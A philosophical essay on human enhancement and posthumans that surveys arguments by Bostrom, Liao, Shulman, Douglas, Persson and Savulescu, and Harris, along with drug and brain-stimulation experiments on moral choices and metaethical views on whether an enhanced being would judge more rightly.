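Frederick also asked people about matters of taste, and found that their scores were unrelated to whether they preferred apples to oranges, beer to wine, or rap concerts to ballet. But 67 per cent of the low scorers preferred the celebrity magazine *People* to the *New Yorker*, while 64 per cent of the high scorers preferred the *New Yorker*. Frederick thinks that choosing a sure $500 over a 15 per cent chance of $1 million is a wrong answer, like saying that the ball costs 10 cents, though this may be too strict for someone who will be evicted tomorrow without the money. He suggests that it makes sense to copy a brilliant neighbour's choice of mortgage, but not Einstein's taste in fruit. He does not call either choice of magazine wrong, because people of different abilities may get different things out of the two.

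Bostrom is less cautious. In the early part of his story about becoming posthuman, you stop watching four hours of television a day and prefer to play the saxophone in a jazz band and work on your first novel. You no longer spend weekends in the pub talking about football with your old friends, and you find new friends to discuss things that seem to you "of greater significance than sport". You still enjoy gossip magazines, but you get more out of Proust. Bostrom says your life has improved "by any reasonable criteria".

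These are the tastes of an educated professional. A reader who loves football might wonder why a sharper mind would not see more in a match, just as it hears more in music. The old friends have also lost a companion, and Bostrom does not say what they think. We can test the judgement by reversing the story. If a lonely saxophonist took a drug, gave up his novel and began to spend happy weekends in the pub, many of us would hesitate to say that his life had become worse.

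Bostrom can reply that the enhanced person is the better judge, because she knows both lives and can appreciate more in each. This is a version of John Stuart Mill's argument from competent judges, which a later section examines. But we don't always need such a judge. Suppose you had wanted to write a novel for years but were too tired every evening to do anything but watch television. An enhancement that gave you more energy would help you do what you already preferred. If you had never wanted to write a novel, the enhancement would have replaced your preferences, and we would need some standard besides your own wishes to call the new ones better.

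A fairly safe standard is that a preference should not depend on a mistake. Someone who buys a useless medicine because she believes it cures arthritis would stop wanting it if she knew it didn't work. More knowledge would rid us of many such preferences, but it would not determine whether we should prefer jazz or football.

### Changing bodies to use fewer resources

A being with excellent taste might still use far more than its share of the world's resources. In *Human Engineering and Climate Change*, Liao, Sandberg and Roache (2012) consider making biomedical changes to people so that they do less damage to the climate. They argue that changes in behaviour and markets might not be enough, and that geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate) might be too risky. They claim only that human engineering deserves consideration, and say it should be voluntary, perhaps with incentives.

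One proposal is to give people a mild intolerance to meat. The Ethics Centre's *Matthew Liao* describes a "meat patch", worn on the arm like a nicotine patch, for people who lack the motivation or willpower to stop eating animal products. The piece puts livestock's share of the emissions from food production at about 60 per cent. If someone wants to give up meat but keeps failing, the patch would help her act on her own preference. But the people who eat the most meat, and see nothing wrong with it, have no reason to wear one.

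Another proposal is to make people smaller, for instance by testing embryos and implanting those likely to grow into shorter adults. Someone a tenth shorter than average with the same proportions would weigh about 27 per cent less, because her width and depth would also be a tenth smaller. She would need less food, though the reduction would be less than 27 per cent, since smaller bodies use more energy per kilo. But being smaller might not reduce her other consumption, such as how often she flies. The method would also be slow, because it wouldn't change the size of today's adults.

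When Liao described these ideas in an interview with The Atlantic, people responded within hours with what Center for Genetics and Society's *Bioengineer Humans to Tackle Climate Change, Say Philosophers* (2012) calls "a torrent of outrage and abuse". There are also reasoned objections. *On the limited appeal of human engineering* argues that every method of reducing height seems to have highly undesirable consequences, and that Liao and his co-authors offer no ethical framework for weighing these against the harm from climate change. The scheme is also voluntary only for the parents. A child whose parents stunted her growth with hormones could complain that she never agreed to it, though a child selected as an embryo has a weaker complaint, since otherwise she would not have existed.

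A public that rejected a tax on beef would also probably not agree to have shorter children. Still, the proposal is useful because it distinguishes consuming better from being better in other ways, which people often confuse. The smaller person would be a better consumer for the environment without being any wiser, happier or more virtuous.

Someone who lived to 300 and consumed half as much each year as we do would consume almost twice as much over a lifetime as one of us who lived to 80. Whether this harmed the climate would depend mainly on how many people were alive at once, and therefore on how many children they had.

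### When everyone improves and nobody gains

A good is positional if its value to the owner depends on how it compares with what other people have. Suppose twenty families want the ten flats that overlook a park, and the ten richest get them. If an enhancement doubled everyone's earning power, the same ten families would get the same flats at about twice the price, so the effort of enhancing themselves would not have given any of the twenty a better view.

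All twenty families might still take the enhancement. If only the ten poorer families took it, they could outbid the others. Each family therefore has a reason to take it whatever the rest do, even if it has unpleasant side effects and all twenty would be better off agreeing to refuse. The economist Fred Hirsch, who popularised the idea of positional goods in the 1970s, compared this to a crowd in which everybody stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

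Bostrom tries to show that much of the value of enhancement does not depend on outranking other people. He imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, paints and musical instruments but no chance of earning money or admiration by using them. He expects that the most musical of them would work at their music at least as hard as the others, though he offers this as a guess. He also admits that people may have become good at music because they already loved it, in which case their enthusiasm is not evidence that greater ability is worth more. But he is surely right that some gains do not depend on rank, since everyone would hear more in music if everyone's hearing improved.

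Height is partly positional, which slightly strengthens the case made by Liao and his co-authors. A child much shorter than her classmates might suffer for it, but if all children were shorter by the same proportion, their relative heights would stay the same. However, the first parents to volunteer would put their own children at a disadvantage.

### Utility monsters

The remaining kind of better consumer gets more well-being out of whatever it consumes. This is a problem for the view that we should distribute goods so as to produce the greatest total well-being. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", which gains far more from whatever we give up than we lose. The view seems to require us to sacrifice everything to it.

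In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the possibility of beings that are superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being, which they call "super-beneficiaries". Their main examples are conscious digital minds, which might need very few resources to live, think much faster than we do, and feel more intense pleasure. Such a being need not have a higher moral status than ours. It gets more well-being from the same resources, even if each unit of its well-being counts exactly as much as a unit of ours.

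Suppose nine humans and one super-beneficiary have 109 units of food and fuel to share. Each human's well-being is the square root of his or her share, so that every extra unit helps less than the one before. The super-beneficiary's well-being is ten times the square root of its share. The total is greatest when one more unit would do equal good wherever it went, and this happens when each human has 1 unit and the super-beneficiary has 100. If extra units did not become less useful, it would get all 109. The table compares this with three other ways of sharing:

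| Rule | Each human's share | Super-beneficiary's share | Each human's well-being | Super-beneficiary's well-being | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 109 |
| Priority to the worse off | 8.0 | 37.1 | 2.8 | 60.9 | 86.3 |
| Equal shares | 10.9 | 10.9 | 3.3 | 33.0 | 62.7 |
| Equal well-being | 12.1 | 0.12 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 34.8 |

Egalitarians object that maximizing total well-being leaves the humans with almost nothing. But they have to say what should be equal. If it is well-being, the super-beneficiary gets about a hundredth of the resources each human gets, which penalizes it for needing less. Equal shares of resources seem fairer, and they are more practical because we can measure food and fuel. They would be less fair if some people were ill and needed more than others to live equally well.

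A further objection to equality of well-being is that if the super-beneficiary were happy without consuming anything, making it miserable would increase equality but help nobody. Prioritarians avoid this problem because they do not value equality itself. They hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they see nothing good in harming the super-beneficiary unless somebody else gains.

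The table uses a mild version of this view, which adds up the square roots of everyone's well-being. This gives each human eight times as much as maximising total well-being does. But if the super-beneficiary were a million times as efficient as a human, rather than ten times, the same rule would give it 99.9 per cent of everything. A stronger version, which adds up logarithms, would give everyone equal shares however efficient the super-beneficiary was. So prioritarians can avoid giving the super-beneficiary almost everything, but only if they give enough extra weight to the worse off, and they disagree about how much is enough.

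Defenders of the greatest total may reply that we should not trust our reactions to such an odd case. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that we cannot really imagine a life millions of times as good as ours. Bostrom similarly suggests, in his paper on becoming posthuman, that an experience that would overwhelm us might be merely "spicy" to a posthuman. But we don't have to imagine such an individual, because a million digital minds that are inexpensive to run, each about as happy as we are, could together have the same claim on our resources.

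A happier being is not necessarily a super-beneficiary. Someone who was blissful whatever happened would gain nothing from another loaf of bread, so maximizing total well-being would mean giving the loaf to somebody hungry. A being that wanted the loaf would have to show that it would gain more from it than we would. Nobody knows how to compare gains across such different minds, and the being would have an obvious motive to exaggerate.

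Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise for a very rich future, in which super-beneficiaries would receive 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans the other 0.01 per cent. The total would be almost as great as possible, and humans might still be far richer than they are now, provided digital minds made the world many thousands of times wealthier. Out of 109 units, the nine humans would share about a hundredth of a unit.

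## Would an enhanced being behave more ethically?

An enhanced being could decide to leave us a loaf of bread even if it would benefit from the bread more than we would. Its choice would depend on its motives, and some philosophers hope that biology will one day let us improve people's motives as well as their memories. In *Moral enhancement*, Forsberg and Douglas describe moral enhancements as changes that aim to improve a person morally, for example by making her do the right thing, or act from the right motives, more often.

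Mark Rowlands (2018), in *What is Moral Enhancement?*, argues that moral enhancement has no clear meaning because "being moral" has none. People go wrong in many ways and for many reasons, so there is no single fault for a treatment to correct. We need a theory of what morality requires before we can say that a treatment has improved somebody morally.

### One drug, three standards

Suppose Nadia allocates council flats and takes a pill that makes her feel other people's distress much more vividly. A family comes to her office in tears. Another family has waited longer and lives in worse conditions, but Nadia knows them only as a reference number. She gives the flat to the family in her office.

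The Scottish philosopher David Hume based morality on sentiment, so a follower of his would welcome stronger sympathy, at least at first. But Hume also noticed that we sympathise more with people close to us, and he thought moral judgement requires us to correct for this bias. The pill has strengthened Nadia's sympathy without helping her correct for the bias.

Aristotle held that a virtuous person has the right feelings towards the right people and to the right degree, and that knowing what these are takes practical wisdom. The pill may have brought Nadia closer to the right degree of feeling if she used to be cold, but it has taken her further from it if she already cried in the car park after every shift.

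A follower of Immanuel Kant would say that Nadia acts well if she acts on a principle she could want everyone to follow. She has broken a fair rule because of a feeling, and on this view the kindness of the feeling doesn't excuse her. A Kantian need not reject the pill altogether, since Kant's later writings give sympathy a useful role, perhaps in helping us notice when people need help. But a Kantian would not count the feeling itself as the improvement.

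Nadia's mistake is realistic. In 1995 the American psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues told people about a seriously ill girl on a charity's waiting list. Participants asked to imagine her feelings were more likely to move her ahead of children who needed help more. *Better living through chemistry* similarly argues that MDMA (ecstasy), which increases compassion, would make people behave worse when morality requires them to follow abstract principles or help distant strangers.

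### Weakening bad motives

Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, tries to find a change that would be good according to every plausible moral theory. On his definition, a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way she can reasonably expect to give her better motives, taken together, than she would otherwise have had. He doesn't claim that she will have a better character or always act better.

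Douglas proposes weakening "counter-moral emotions" rather than strengthening good ones. One of his examples is a strong aversion to certain racial groups. This aversion is a bad motive in itself, and it can also interfere with good motives by biasing reasoning and preventing sympathy. Kantians and Humeans therefore both have a reason to want less of it. His other example is the impulse to violence. Douglas admits that this is sometimes useful, as when you see somebody being attacked in the street, but it is usually bad when someone has just spilt a drink.

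A Kantian might object that if people change their own motives, the new motives are only as good as the reasons for the change. Douglas answers with the story of a neo-Nazi who goes to a rally to protest against Jews moving to his city. He is sickened by the other protesters' behaviour and impressed by the dignity of the Jewish onlookers, and he goes home with much less hatred. His motives have improved, although he went to the rally out of racism.

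Another objection is that only reasoning can be morally good or bad, so a drug that alters emotions cannot make anyone's motives better. Douglas replies that emotions can corrupt reasoning, so weakening them may let someone reason correctly. A very strict Kantian could say that reasoning has no moral worth if emotions are able to disturb it at all. But that would mean that training yourself to control your racism doesn't improve your motives either, which is hard to believe.

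Douglas defends moral enhancement only for a person who freely chooses, for the best reasons, to take a drug with no side effects. The American philosopher Michael Sandel has argued that enhancement shows too little acceptance of what we have been given. Douglas answers that our own bad motives are the last things we should accept. He set out only to refute the view that biomedical enhancement is always wrong, and his argument does so. But most of the difficulty with real drugs comes from their side effects, which his example excludes.

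Even a perfect drug might have bad effects on how other people behave. Douglas imagines two fishermen, Jack and Jim, who agree to limit their catch so that stocks can recover. Neither can see what the other catches, but each can see what sort of person the other is. Jim always does what is best for himself. In a second pair, the selfish one is Sam, who puts a slightly different value on future stocks. The table gives the benefit to Jim and to Sam of each choice:

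| | If his partner overfishes | If his partner keeps to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Jim keeps to the limit | 5 | 10 |
| Jim overfishes | 1 | 11 |
| Sam keeps to the limit | 1 | 10 |
| Sam overfishes | 5 | 9 |

If Jack is selfish too, Jim keeps to the fishing limit, because he gets 5 instead of 1. If Jack becomes a better man, Jim overfishes, because he can get 11 instead of 10. Sam does the opposite and becomes honest when his partner does. Douglas concludes that moral enhancement is unlikely to increase cheating overall. Hauskeller worries more about what happens if only some people become more generous. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the danger is that stingy people could exploit them until cooperation broke down.

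### Cleverer people with the same motives

Some philosophers think we need moral enhancement urgently. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu published the best-known argument for this in 2008 and restated it in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), a reply to their main critic. They start from the claim that human moral psychology evolved in small groups. We care about people we know and can be hostile to outsiders, which did limited damage when the worst weapon was a spear. Now a few states could destroy civilisation with nuclear weapons, and they expect biological weapons and other technologies to give millions of people similar power. Cognitive enhancement would speed up the science that makes this possible. Hauskeller raises a less dramatic version of the worry in *Making better humans better* (2013). He quotes a magazine's hope that smart drugs will give us wiser Wall Street executives,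 and replies that the executives will probably find better ways to enrich themselves.

A very small number of bad people can make a catastrophe likely if many people have the means to cause one. Suppose a million people are each able to release a lethal virus, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that nobody does is (1 − 1/1,000,000) raised to the power of 1,000,000, or about 37 per cent, which leaves a 63 per cent chance of a release. If moral enhancement made every one of them ten times less likely to do it, the risk would fall to just under 10 per cent a year, but the risk over ten years would still be about 63 per cent.

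Making the average person kinder would not help much, then, unless the treatment also reached the few who might release the virus, and they are the least likely to volunteer. Persson and Savulescu therefore concluded in 2008 that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. Critics reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this would need the harsh social control that moral enhancement was supposed to make unnecessary. The people running the programme would also have enormous power before they had been enhanced themselves.

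The main critic, the British philosopher John Harris, attacks the premise that it is easier to do great harm than great good in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). Persson and Savulescu had pointed out that the gunman at Virginia Tech in 2007 killed 32 people in a couple of minutes, and that one can almost never save 32 lives so quickly. Harris's counterexample is Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who probably saved all 290 people on an airliner in 2009 by overpowering a man trying to blow it up; vaccination has saved far more people.

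Persson and Savulescu reply that anyone with a car could drive into a crowd today, but most people will never get the chance to save as many lives, because that takes a threat they happen to be able to stop. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if you remove one card. They are right, and this is enough for their argument. They are less convincing when they add that a rescuer can't take credit for all the good in the life she saves, because many other conditions are also necessary for it. It seems petty to give someone who pulls a child out of a pond credit for only part of the child's future.

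Harris's stronger objection is that wickedness is only one source of catastrophe. Incompetent people can cause disasters too, and we need clever scientists to deal with epidemics and asteroids. If we delay cognitive enhancement until we have perfected moral enhancement, people will die because research was too slow to save them. Persson and Savulescu answer that they never asked for such a delay, since finding a moral enhancement would take a lot of science. They want both kinds of enhancement, and admit that a biological method of moral enhancement may arrive too late.

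They would aim to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which they believe have a biological basis. As evidence they cite similarities between identical twins and the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's claim that women on average have more empathy than men. They even suggest using biomedical methods to make men in general more like the men who resemble women in empathy and aggression. But differences between the sexes may come partly from upbringing, and even if they were wholly biological, a drug might not be able to reproduce them safely. Pairing altruism with justice is sensible, though, because it was a sense of justice that Nadia needed.

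### Reasoning, education and the freedom to do wrong

Harris thinks the best way to improve people morally is to improve their reasoning and knowledge. In his view, racism usually involves false beliefs, which education can correct, and he doubts that it is a gut reaction like a fear of spiders. He credits education, law and public disapproval with greatly reducing racism over the past century. He also doubts that a drug could weaken bad aversions without weakening good ones, such as the strong aversion we ought to feel to someone who tortures people we love.

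This is a good reply to anyone who wants to correct ignorance with a drug, but some moral failings don't come from ignorance. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas's reply to Harris, describes a judge who grew up among racists. The judge knows that his upbringing still biases him against black defendants, and he wants to be fair. More facts about race would not help him, because he has no false beliefs left to correct. Persson and Savulescu point out that Harris himself admits that we are bad at doing what we know we should. Philosophers call this weakness of will, which by definition is not a lack of knowledge.

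Cognitive and moral enhancement may also overlap. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) argues that improving someone's thinking partly requires aiming at certain moral goods. Myside bias is a plausible example, since a person who cannot give opponents a fair hearing thinks worse and treats them worse.

Harris's other objection concerns freedom. In John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says he made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris argues that if a treatment made it impossible for us to do wrong, doing right would no longer be a choice, so there would be no virtue in it.

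Persson and Savulescu answer that moral enhancement would not reduce our freedom, whether or not our actions are fully determined. If they are, and we are still free, the treatment would only change what we are determined to do. If our freedom requires that our actions not be fully determined, no treatment could be completely effective while we kept that freedom. They add that a decent person today could not bring herself to torture a child, and nobody thinks her less free for it. The first case needs more argument, because a hypnotist could also determine what someone does, and many people who think freedom is compatible with determinism would say that whether the person is free depends on how the hypnotist does it. Douglas has a better answer for the judge, whose bias works against what he wants, so weakening it makes him freer to do what he has already decided to do.

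The objection applies better to Persson and Savulescu's "God Machine", an imaginary computer that predicts our decisions and stops us from committing atrocities. Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend it in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*. They claim that it would leave us with extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the freedom we would lose. If the machine stops a man from committing murder, he is no better than he was, so Harris is right that there is no virtue in his failure to kill, but his intended victim survives. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, points out that Harris's side still has to explain why the freedom to do wrong matters more than people behaving morally.

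### What drugs do to moral choices

Many of the arguments assume drugs that don't exist, but researchers have tested how some existing drugs affect moral choices. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers citalopram, a common antidepressant that increases the effect of the brain chemical serotonin. They compared it with a placebo and a drug that acts on a different brain chemical. The volunteers judged dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. On citalopram, they were more likely to call such an act forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid.

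They also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People refused fewer unfair offers on citalopram. The drug had stronger effects on people who were more empathetic to begin with.

These changes are not obviously moral improvements. Someone who believes in saving as many lives as possible will think the drug made people's judgement worse, since they let five people die instead of one. A Kantian may agree with their verdict but doubt that they had a good reason for it. Accepting an unfair offer spares the other player a loss, but also lets him get away with being unfair. *Normal Human Variation* describes Harris and his colleague Sarah Chan as sceptical that any such pill improves on education and moral reasoning. But it also notes that doctors already prescribe citalopram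 widely, so if the drug does alter moral judgement, it may already be doing so without anyone having chosen that effect.

A second experiment tested real choices about pain. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, studied 175 healthy adults, some of whom took citalopram, some levodopa (a drug for Parkinson's disease that raises levels of dopamine), and some a placebo. They could earn more money by accepting additional mildly painful electric shocks, either for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. From their choices, the researchers worked out how much they would pay on average to prevent one shock:

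| | Shock to oneself | Shock to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 35p | 44p |
| Citalopram | 60p | 73p |
| Levodopa | About 35p | About 35p |

People on the placebo would pay about a quarter more to spare the stranger pain than to spare themselves. Citalopram raised both amounts but left the ratio between them almost the same. It seems to have made people more reluctant to cause pain to anyone, but not more concerned for the stranger relative to themselves. People on levodopa showed no extra concern for the stranger.

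One hypothesis that would fit these results, described in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, is that serotonin helps people hold back from acting when they expect something unpleasant to follow. Holding back is usually right when acting would hurt somebody, but it is wrong when someone has to report a violent colleague or cause a patient pain to treat her. The 2015 study supports the earlier one with a different task, though the same researcher led both.

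The hormone oxytocin once seemed more promising. The review of Hauskeller's book mentions evidence that it makes players in the ultimatum game more generous. But *Oxytocin Promotes Human Ethnocentrism* (2011), by Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues, found that it increased men's favouritism towards their own group more than their hostility to outsiders. The researchers gave Dutch men a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo. In one task, the men had to decide whether to sacrifice one person, who had either a typical Dutch name or a German or Arab one, to save several others. Men given oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice the person with the Dutch name, while the name made no clear difference among men given the placebo.

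This would be a serious problem for anyone who hoped to make people nicer with oxytocin, but the research has not been very reliable. When Carolyn Declerck and her colleagues repeated a famous experiment on oxytocin and trust with 677 people in 2020, they found no overall effect, so oxytocin spray may not do much.

### Electric currents and honesty

In 2013 Christian Ruff, Giuseppe Ugazio and Ernst Fehr used a weak electric current to stimulate the right side of the prefrontal cortex in 63 volunteers, who decided how much money to share with another player. In some rounds, the other player could punish them for sharing too little. A current that made the area more excitable led people to share more when they could be punished, but less when they couldn't. Reversing the current had the opposite effects. Neither current changed what they thought was fair.

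In 2017 Ruff, Ugazio and two colleagues asked 145 people to roll dice in private and report the results, which determined their pay. Many lied. Brain stimulation greatly reduced the lying, but in a further experiment with 156 people it did so only when the liar, rather than somebody else, received the money.

Both experiments changed behaviour in one situation without making people more ethical in general, and the first made them behave worse when nobody could punish them. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* similarly concludes that stimulation will probably alter a person's tendency to make certain moral decisions but not others. The paper treats this limit as an answer to Harris, because someone who can still do wrong has not lost the freedom to fall. But the limit is also disappointing for anyone who hoped to make people good in general.

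### Are intelligent people more cooperative?

If direct methods are so limited, perhaps good behaviour would come as a by-product of intelligence. The best evidence for this comes from repeated games. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get £3 each, and if both cheat, they get £1 each. If only one cheats, he gets £4 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a selfish player does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

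Now suppose that after each round there is a 75 per cent chance of another, so that a game lasts four rounds on average, and that each player will cooperate until the other cheats and then cheat for the rest of the game. If both cooperate throughout, each can expect 4 × £3 = £12. Someone who cheats in the first round gets £4 and then £1 in each later round, of which there are three on average, so he can expect only £7. In general, if *p* is the chance of another round, cooperation pays when

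3 / (1 − *p*) ≥ 4 + *p* / (1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is at least one third.

Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos had people play a game of this kind in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They gave participants a reasoning test, then grouped high scorers together and low scorers together without telling them. The groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but as they played more games, the high-scoring groups came to cooperate most of the time and the low-scoring groups much less. Being agreeable or conscientious also helped, but the effect soon faded. The more intelligent players were better at seeing how cheating would hurt them in the long run and at sticking to a strategy.

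In a later study, the same researchers found more cooperation overall when they mixed the two kinds of player than when they separated them. The less intelligent players earned more in mixed groups, but the more intelligent ones earned less and punished cheating more harshly.

This is good news for a society of highly intelligent beings who depend on one another, but it is not evidence that they would have better motives. A completely selfish player who understood these games would cooperate too, because cooperation is profitable. He would stop once cheating became profitable, such as in a round he knew was the last. A posthuman that never expected to need us, and had nothing to fear from us, would always be in that position. In 1751, Hume imagined a similar case, in which we lived among rational creatures too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently,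 out of humanity, but would not owe them justice. If we were the weak ones, we would have to rely on the posthuman's humanity, and these experiments do not show whether intelligence increases that.

### Do experts in ethics behave better?

A posthuman might understand ethics far better than we do, but Harris denies that this would have to change its behaviour. He says that ethical expertise is being better at knowing what is good, not "being better at being good", and that someone who knows what is good is still free not to do it. The behaviour of academic ethicists offers some evidence of whether people who know more about ethics act more ethically.

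In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 573 American professors, comparing ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails. For some of these, they also checked what the professors did, for example by looking up voting records and sending emails that appeared to come from students.

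Ethicists had stricter opinions on some of these questions. About 60 per cent of them thought it was wrong to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But they were not significantly less likely than the others to have eaten such meat at their last evening meal. They did not clearly behave better than both of the other groups on any of the eight matters. An earlier study by Schwitzgebel found that specialised books on ethics were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing from libraries than comparable books on other areas of philosophy.

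Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019. Ethicists again reported behaving no better on most questions, but this time they reported eating less meat. These studies compare people who chose different careers, and people who find it hard to be good might be especially drawn to ethics. If so, studying ethics could have improved them without making them better than their colleagues.

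An experiment by Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer avoids this problem. They randomly assigned American students to a class on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, then examined what the students bought on campus with their meal cards. The share of meals containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group. So moral argument can change what people do, at least when it concerns a particular habit that is easy to change. This supports Harris's faith in education a little, though most of the students went on eating meat.

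### Improvements that don't depend on a moral theory

Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, finds no consensus on what features a moral enhancement should have. But some changes would count as improvements on nearly any moral theory. Douglas's judge is the clearest example. If a treatment removed his racial bias and did nothing else, Kantians, Aristotelians, Humeans and consequentialists could all approve. We could also check whether it worked by comparing the sentences he gave black and white defendants for similar crimes. Treating a man who attacks people over spilt drinks is almost as clear an improvement, provided he would still defend a stranger in the street.

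In these cases, we can identify a particular fault and describe what the person would do without it. But increasing empathy, obedience to rules or reluctance to do harm helps in some situations and does damage in others, and people with different moral theories will disagree about which situations matter most. General intelligence and knowledge of ethics can also serve bad aims, like those of Geach's burglar.

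Strengthening people's will would help them do what they already think is right, even when they are mistaken. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gave two examples of this danger in 1974. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, a runaway slave, and feels ashamed when he is too soft-hearted to do it. A stronger will would have made Huck betray Jim. Heinrich Himmler believed in murdering the Jews and was proud that his men had overcome their natural pity. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, distinguishes making people more motivated to be moral from making them morally better. A treatment for weakness of will improves only someone whose principles are already decent, so we would have to know a posthuman's principles before giving it the treatment.

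## Would its moral judgements be more likely to be right?

We would be judging a posthuman's principles by our own, and it might reply that ours need correcting. It might conclude, for example, that parents have no right to raise their own children, and that the state should give every newborn to whichever adults would raise it best. Most of us would be appalled, but people have been appalled before by ideas that their descendants accepted, and this being would have read everything we have and would reason far better than we do. Whether its reading and reasoning make it more likely to be right depends on what a moral judgement is.

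### Three views of moral judgement

Moral realists believe in moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are, accepted or leaned towards realism. If realism is true, a moral judgement is right when it matches the moral facts, as with a judgement about the distance to the Moon and the actual distance.

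A more intelligent being would make better moral judgements if we discover moral facts by reasoning, as we do in mathematics. Bostrom suggests in *Transhumanist Values* (2003) that philosophers may have failed to settle many of their big questions because human brains are not capable of it. But reasoning needs starting points, and the American philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that ours come largely from natural selection. Creatures that felt they ought to look after their own young left more descendants, whether or not it was a moral fact that they ought to. If moral facts had no influence on this process, it would be a coincidence if our starting points matched them. A posthuman that began with the same starting points would reason from them more reliably, and might end up further from the truth than we are. Some moral realists reply that we can recognise certain moral truths just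 by thinking about them, however we came by the ability, in which case a more intelligent being might recognise more of them.

Constructivists believe that a moral principle is true if people would accept it after reasoning in a suitable way. In Rawls's version, people choose the principles for their society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, talented or not. A being's moral judgements would then be more likely to be right if it were better at working out what such people would choose. A posthuman with a thorough understanding of human psychology might be very good at this, but the answer would depend on who was choosing. If the choosers might turn out to be posthumans, who would spend only a small part of a 300-year life bringing up a child, they might mind less about giving babies away. Other constructivists, including Street, begin with what each person already values.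 On their view, two beings with different values could reach opposite conclusions about parents without either making a mistake.

Expressivists think that moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing facts. Someone who says it is wrong to take babies from their parents is expressing opposition to it, a little like booing. The philosopher Simon Blackburn argues that expressivists can still make sense of being right or wrong, because we can criticise the way people form their attitudes, for example out of ignorance or a lack of sympathy. On his view, when I admit that I may be wrong, I mean roughly that my attitude might not survive improvements of a kind I approve of. An expressivist who admires knowledge and consistency can therefore call the posthuman more likely to be right, and by saying so she expresses her trust in it.

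Andy Egan pointed out a difficulty with this in 2007. If my attitude would survive every improvement I approve of, I can't make sense of the idea that it is mistaken, though I can still call yours mistaken. We and the posthuman could each be in this position and regard the other as the one in error. (J. L. Mackie argued that ordinary moral judgements are all false, because they claim an objective authority that nothing has. If he was right, a posthuman could improve on ours only by giving them up.)

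### Judges who define what is right

Some philosophers hold that an act is right because an ideal moral judge would approve of it. On this view, the judge's approval makes the act right, whereas a thermometer reading is only evidence of the temperature. The philosopher Jason Kawall notes that people have found such a theory in Hume and Adam Smith, and that its best-known explicit defence is Roderick Firth's 1952 paper.

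Firth's "ideal observer" knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine all of them at once, including what every person affected would feel. It has no personal interests or attachments, its judgements are consistent, and it is otherwise a normal human being. Firth restricts its knowledge to non-moral facts because his definition would otherwise be circular, with rightness depending on the approval of somebody who already knew what was right. He also requires that all such observers would react the same way. If two of them reacted differently to the posthuman's plan for babies, the plan would be neither right nor wrong on his definition.

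A posthuman might come much closer than we do to knowing all the facts and imagining them vividly, but there is no reason to expect it to be disinterested. It would be a party to many of the disputes it was judging, and myside bias seems to be as bad in intelligent people as in anyone else. It also would not be normal in other respects, although this matters only if Firth was right to include ordinary human reactions in the standard.

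The American philosopher David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), ties value more closely to the people whose values are in question. Roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing something, he means wanting to want it. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't does not value it. The main ideal condition is that we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible.

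Bostrom uses Lewis's theory of value to answer people who think transhumanists want us to abandon human values. Someone who has always been deaf might love Bach's music if she could hear it, so in Lewis's sense it might already be a value for her. Bostrom argues that some posthuman values may likewise already be ours, though we cannot yet appreciate them.

He is right that they may be, but the theory does not favour posthuman life over any other kind. Perhaps posthuman pleasures would leave us cold if we were fully acquainted with them, and a village baker's life would appeal to us all. The argument also assumes that enhancement would acquaint us with new things without changing what we are disposed to value. A surgeon who gives a deaf woman her hearing makes it possible for her to get to know Bach. If he also rewired her to love the sound of a dentist's drill, her loving it would not show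 that the sound had been a value for her all along.

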